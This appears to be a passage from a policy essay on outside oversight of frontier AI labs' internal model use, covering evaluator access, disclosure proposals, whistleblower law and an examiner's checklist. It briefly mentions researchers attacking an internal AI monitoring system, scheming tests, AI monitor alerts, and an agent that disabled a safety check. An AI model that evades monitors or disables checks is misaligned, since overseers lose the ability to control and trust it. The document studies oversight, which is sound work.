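Each of the two teams has only six people. Six people reading full time, at 15 minutes per transcript, would get through about 960 transcripts a week, while Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at any one time. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He is right if auditing means checking everything. A small team can still do much good if it makes its own choices about where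 to look, because nobody at the company then knows which record it will open next.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Between those dates, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. These publications show that outsiders can find faults and report them. Outside review will face a harder test when an embedded evaluator finds a danger sign that the company would rather keep quiet.

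MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit may test only whether a company did what it promised, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

### What companies could tell governments and the public

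Governments already receive some information. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. Developers also made a voluntary commitment, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, details that they cannot publish.

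The security risk is fairly low if officials receive test results and incident reports rather than algorithms, although a foreign power might hack the agency that stores them. The larger problem is that officials may have no way to check what they receive. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that figure is roughly right, officials who knew only about the famous attack would have badly underestimated how many danger signs OpenAI had recorded.

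Three papers propose ways to fill the gaps in what companies disclose about internal deployment.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, recommends that companies test models for scheming before their staff start using them. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Companies would also by then have written a "system card" describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Selected government agencies and cleared staff would read the card, which adds expert readers at limited security risk but leaves the public out. Governments could offer companies energy or better security in return, and the two sides would prepare joint emergency plans.

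*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three weaknesses in the law: rules that may not cover internal systems, checks made at a single moment although internal systems keep changing, and regulators who know much less than the companies do. Regular reports and incident reports would help with the second and third weaknesses, but they would not solve the first if a company can argue that its internal model falls outside the rules.

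Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed list. They also define internal deployment more broadly than the other two papers, including models available to customers if the company also uses them for sensitive work such as training other models. Under a narrower definition, a company could stop reporting on a model the day it went on sale, even if the company was using that model to build its successor.

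Developers would publish a short account and give sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. For companies that cannot answer the whole list, the paper gives priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
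3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is useful for counting witnesses. But the approximate number of employees with access to internal models is only on the paper's longer list, not among the four priority questions. A company could answer all four and still leave outsiders unable to make even a first estimate of how many people might have seen a danger sign.

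Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, and that fear of publicity might discourage a company from examining itself too closely. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that someone may check later. The risk of a later check may deter lies more than omissions. They also describe a more direct check, in which four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models, and METR published one risk report covering them all.

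### Kokotajlo's proposal for ten thousand outside researchers

In his post for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed telling far more people than any of these papers would. He said he was less sure of his policy ideas than of his account of the danger. They were:

- Chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and state that doing so would be unsafe and unethical.
- Once its models reach agreed scores, a company publishes its best internal results on every ability of interest.
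- At least ten thousand outside researchers can use every model that the company still uses internally, under heavy monitoring.
- The company publishes and updates a safety case, a written argument that its systems do not endanger people, and invites comments.
- Employees may criticize the safety case on social media without asking the company to approve their posts first.

Researchers would use the models through an online interface, without receiving the weights. He expected the plan to put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into studying the models and the safety cases. The small group would still make the decisions, but it would have to hear from many more people.

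Such access would be very good for revealing a model's habits. Suppose a model deceives its user in one session out of 10,000, and each researcher runs 100 sessions. Ten thousand researchers would together see about 100 examples. A hundred researchers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one, so a much smaller and more carefully vetted group would provide part of the benefit. Neither group would learn about a single incident on the company's own computers, such as the night when the agent disabled the check, because that requires the company's transcripts.

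The obvious objection is that spies and criminals would be among the ten thousand. They could use the model for hacking without stealing it, and rivals could learn what it does well or train their own systems on its answers. Foreign governments would also see from published scores how far ahead the company was.

Kokotajlo accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but said that people tend to exaggerate this downside and that company leaders and the White House would be especially prone to do so. He expected China to find out about the project anyway, so he thought a safety case would mostly contain information that China already had or that would not help it build AI faster.

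This reply is strong when applied to the safety case and the existence of a powerful model. It is weaker when applied to access to the model itself, because a criminal gang has no intelligence service and would benefit from an account. Heavy monitoring reduces that risk, but OpenAI still decided to limit its latest model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A company could reasonably publish scores and a safety case immediately and admit outside researchers in stages, starting with models whose misuse would do the least harm.

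His last proposal, on employees' posts, would be easy to try and could help people give warnings more than its place in the list suggests. Employees who are allowed to criticize the safety case openly don't have to become whistleblowers to do it. But a company could make this right meaningless by denying promotions to people who use it.

### Whom the law protects

Someone who has seen a danger sign may keep quiet if the company can punish her for reporting it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected a "covered employee" of a frontier developer, meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities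 pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

An engineer who works on making training faster may find the clearest evidence of deception and still fall outside this definition. So does a contractor who reads transcripts. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic's employees either, so their protection depends on their contract and on METR. Other California law protects employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law to the authorities, so the gap matters most when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no rule.

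Suppose 100 people at a developer can recognize a danger sign and report it with evidence. Twelve have jobs that fit the law's definition of who is protected, 58 are other employees and 30 are contractors. Assume that people with legal protection have a 2% chance of reporting within a year and people without it have a 0.2% chance. Both rates are invented, because nobody has measured how much protection changes willingness to report. If the law protected all 100 people, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. If it protects only the 12, the chance is about 34%, even though just as many people saw the sign. Even without measured rates, an examiner should always record how many of her witnesses the law covers.

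The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and a company could not make them sign these rights away. The bill protects nobody unless it is enacted, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

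The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, former staff, and people who work for subcontractors and suppliers. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities take no proper action, usually within three months, or if the public faces imminent danger.

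The EU's whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people than California law does, but only when they report a breach of EU law. A danger sign in a model that a company uses only internally may not count as a breach, and it is unclear how far the directive helps an engineer who lives and works in San Francisco. If two people see the same transcript, the one in Paris could therefore be protected while the one in California is not, or the reverse if no EU rule covers the model.

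### A checklist for one danger sign

An examiner should complete this list separately for each danger sign and write "unknown" wherever she cannot see the record. For classified work, she should ask an auditor with a security clearance to fill in those entries.

| Question | Record that answers it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who could open the evidence while there was still time to act? | Permission lists with dates | Names added after testing ended |
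| Who opened it and understood it? | Access logs, interviews and planted tests | People opened only the summaries |
| Who could connect evidence from different compartments? | Names that appear on more than one access list | Only executives who want to release the model |
| When did safety staff join the project? | Dates on which the company read them in | Days before release, or never |
| What did the company tell all staff? | Notices compared with the incident log | Notices that are late, vague or missing |
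| How many transcripts did people read at random? | Sampling rules and reading logs | Secret projects left out of the draw |
| Which runs did AI monitors cover, and who read each alert? | Computing records and alert logs | Unmonitored runs, or alerts with no named reader |
| What may outside evaluators see, and whom may they interview? | Contracts and lists of refused requests | Staff cannot reach them without the company knowing |
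| May evaluators publish findings about internal models? | Publication terms and redactions | The company can block an unfavourable finding |
| What have governments received? | Reports filed, with the records behind them | Summaries that no official can check |
| What does the public know about the strongest internal model? | Public statements compared with the date of first internal use | Months of use before any announcement |
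| Whom may each witness lawfully tell, and does the law protect her? | Job descriptions, contracts and written instructions | Most witnesses fall outside the legal definition |
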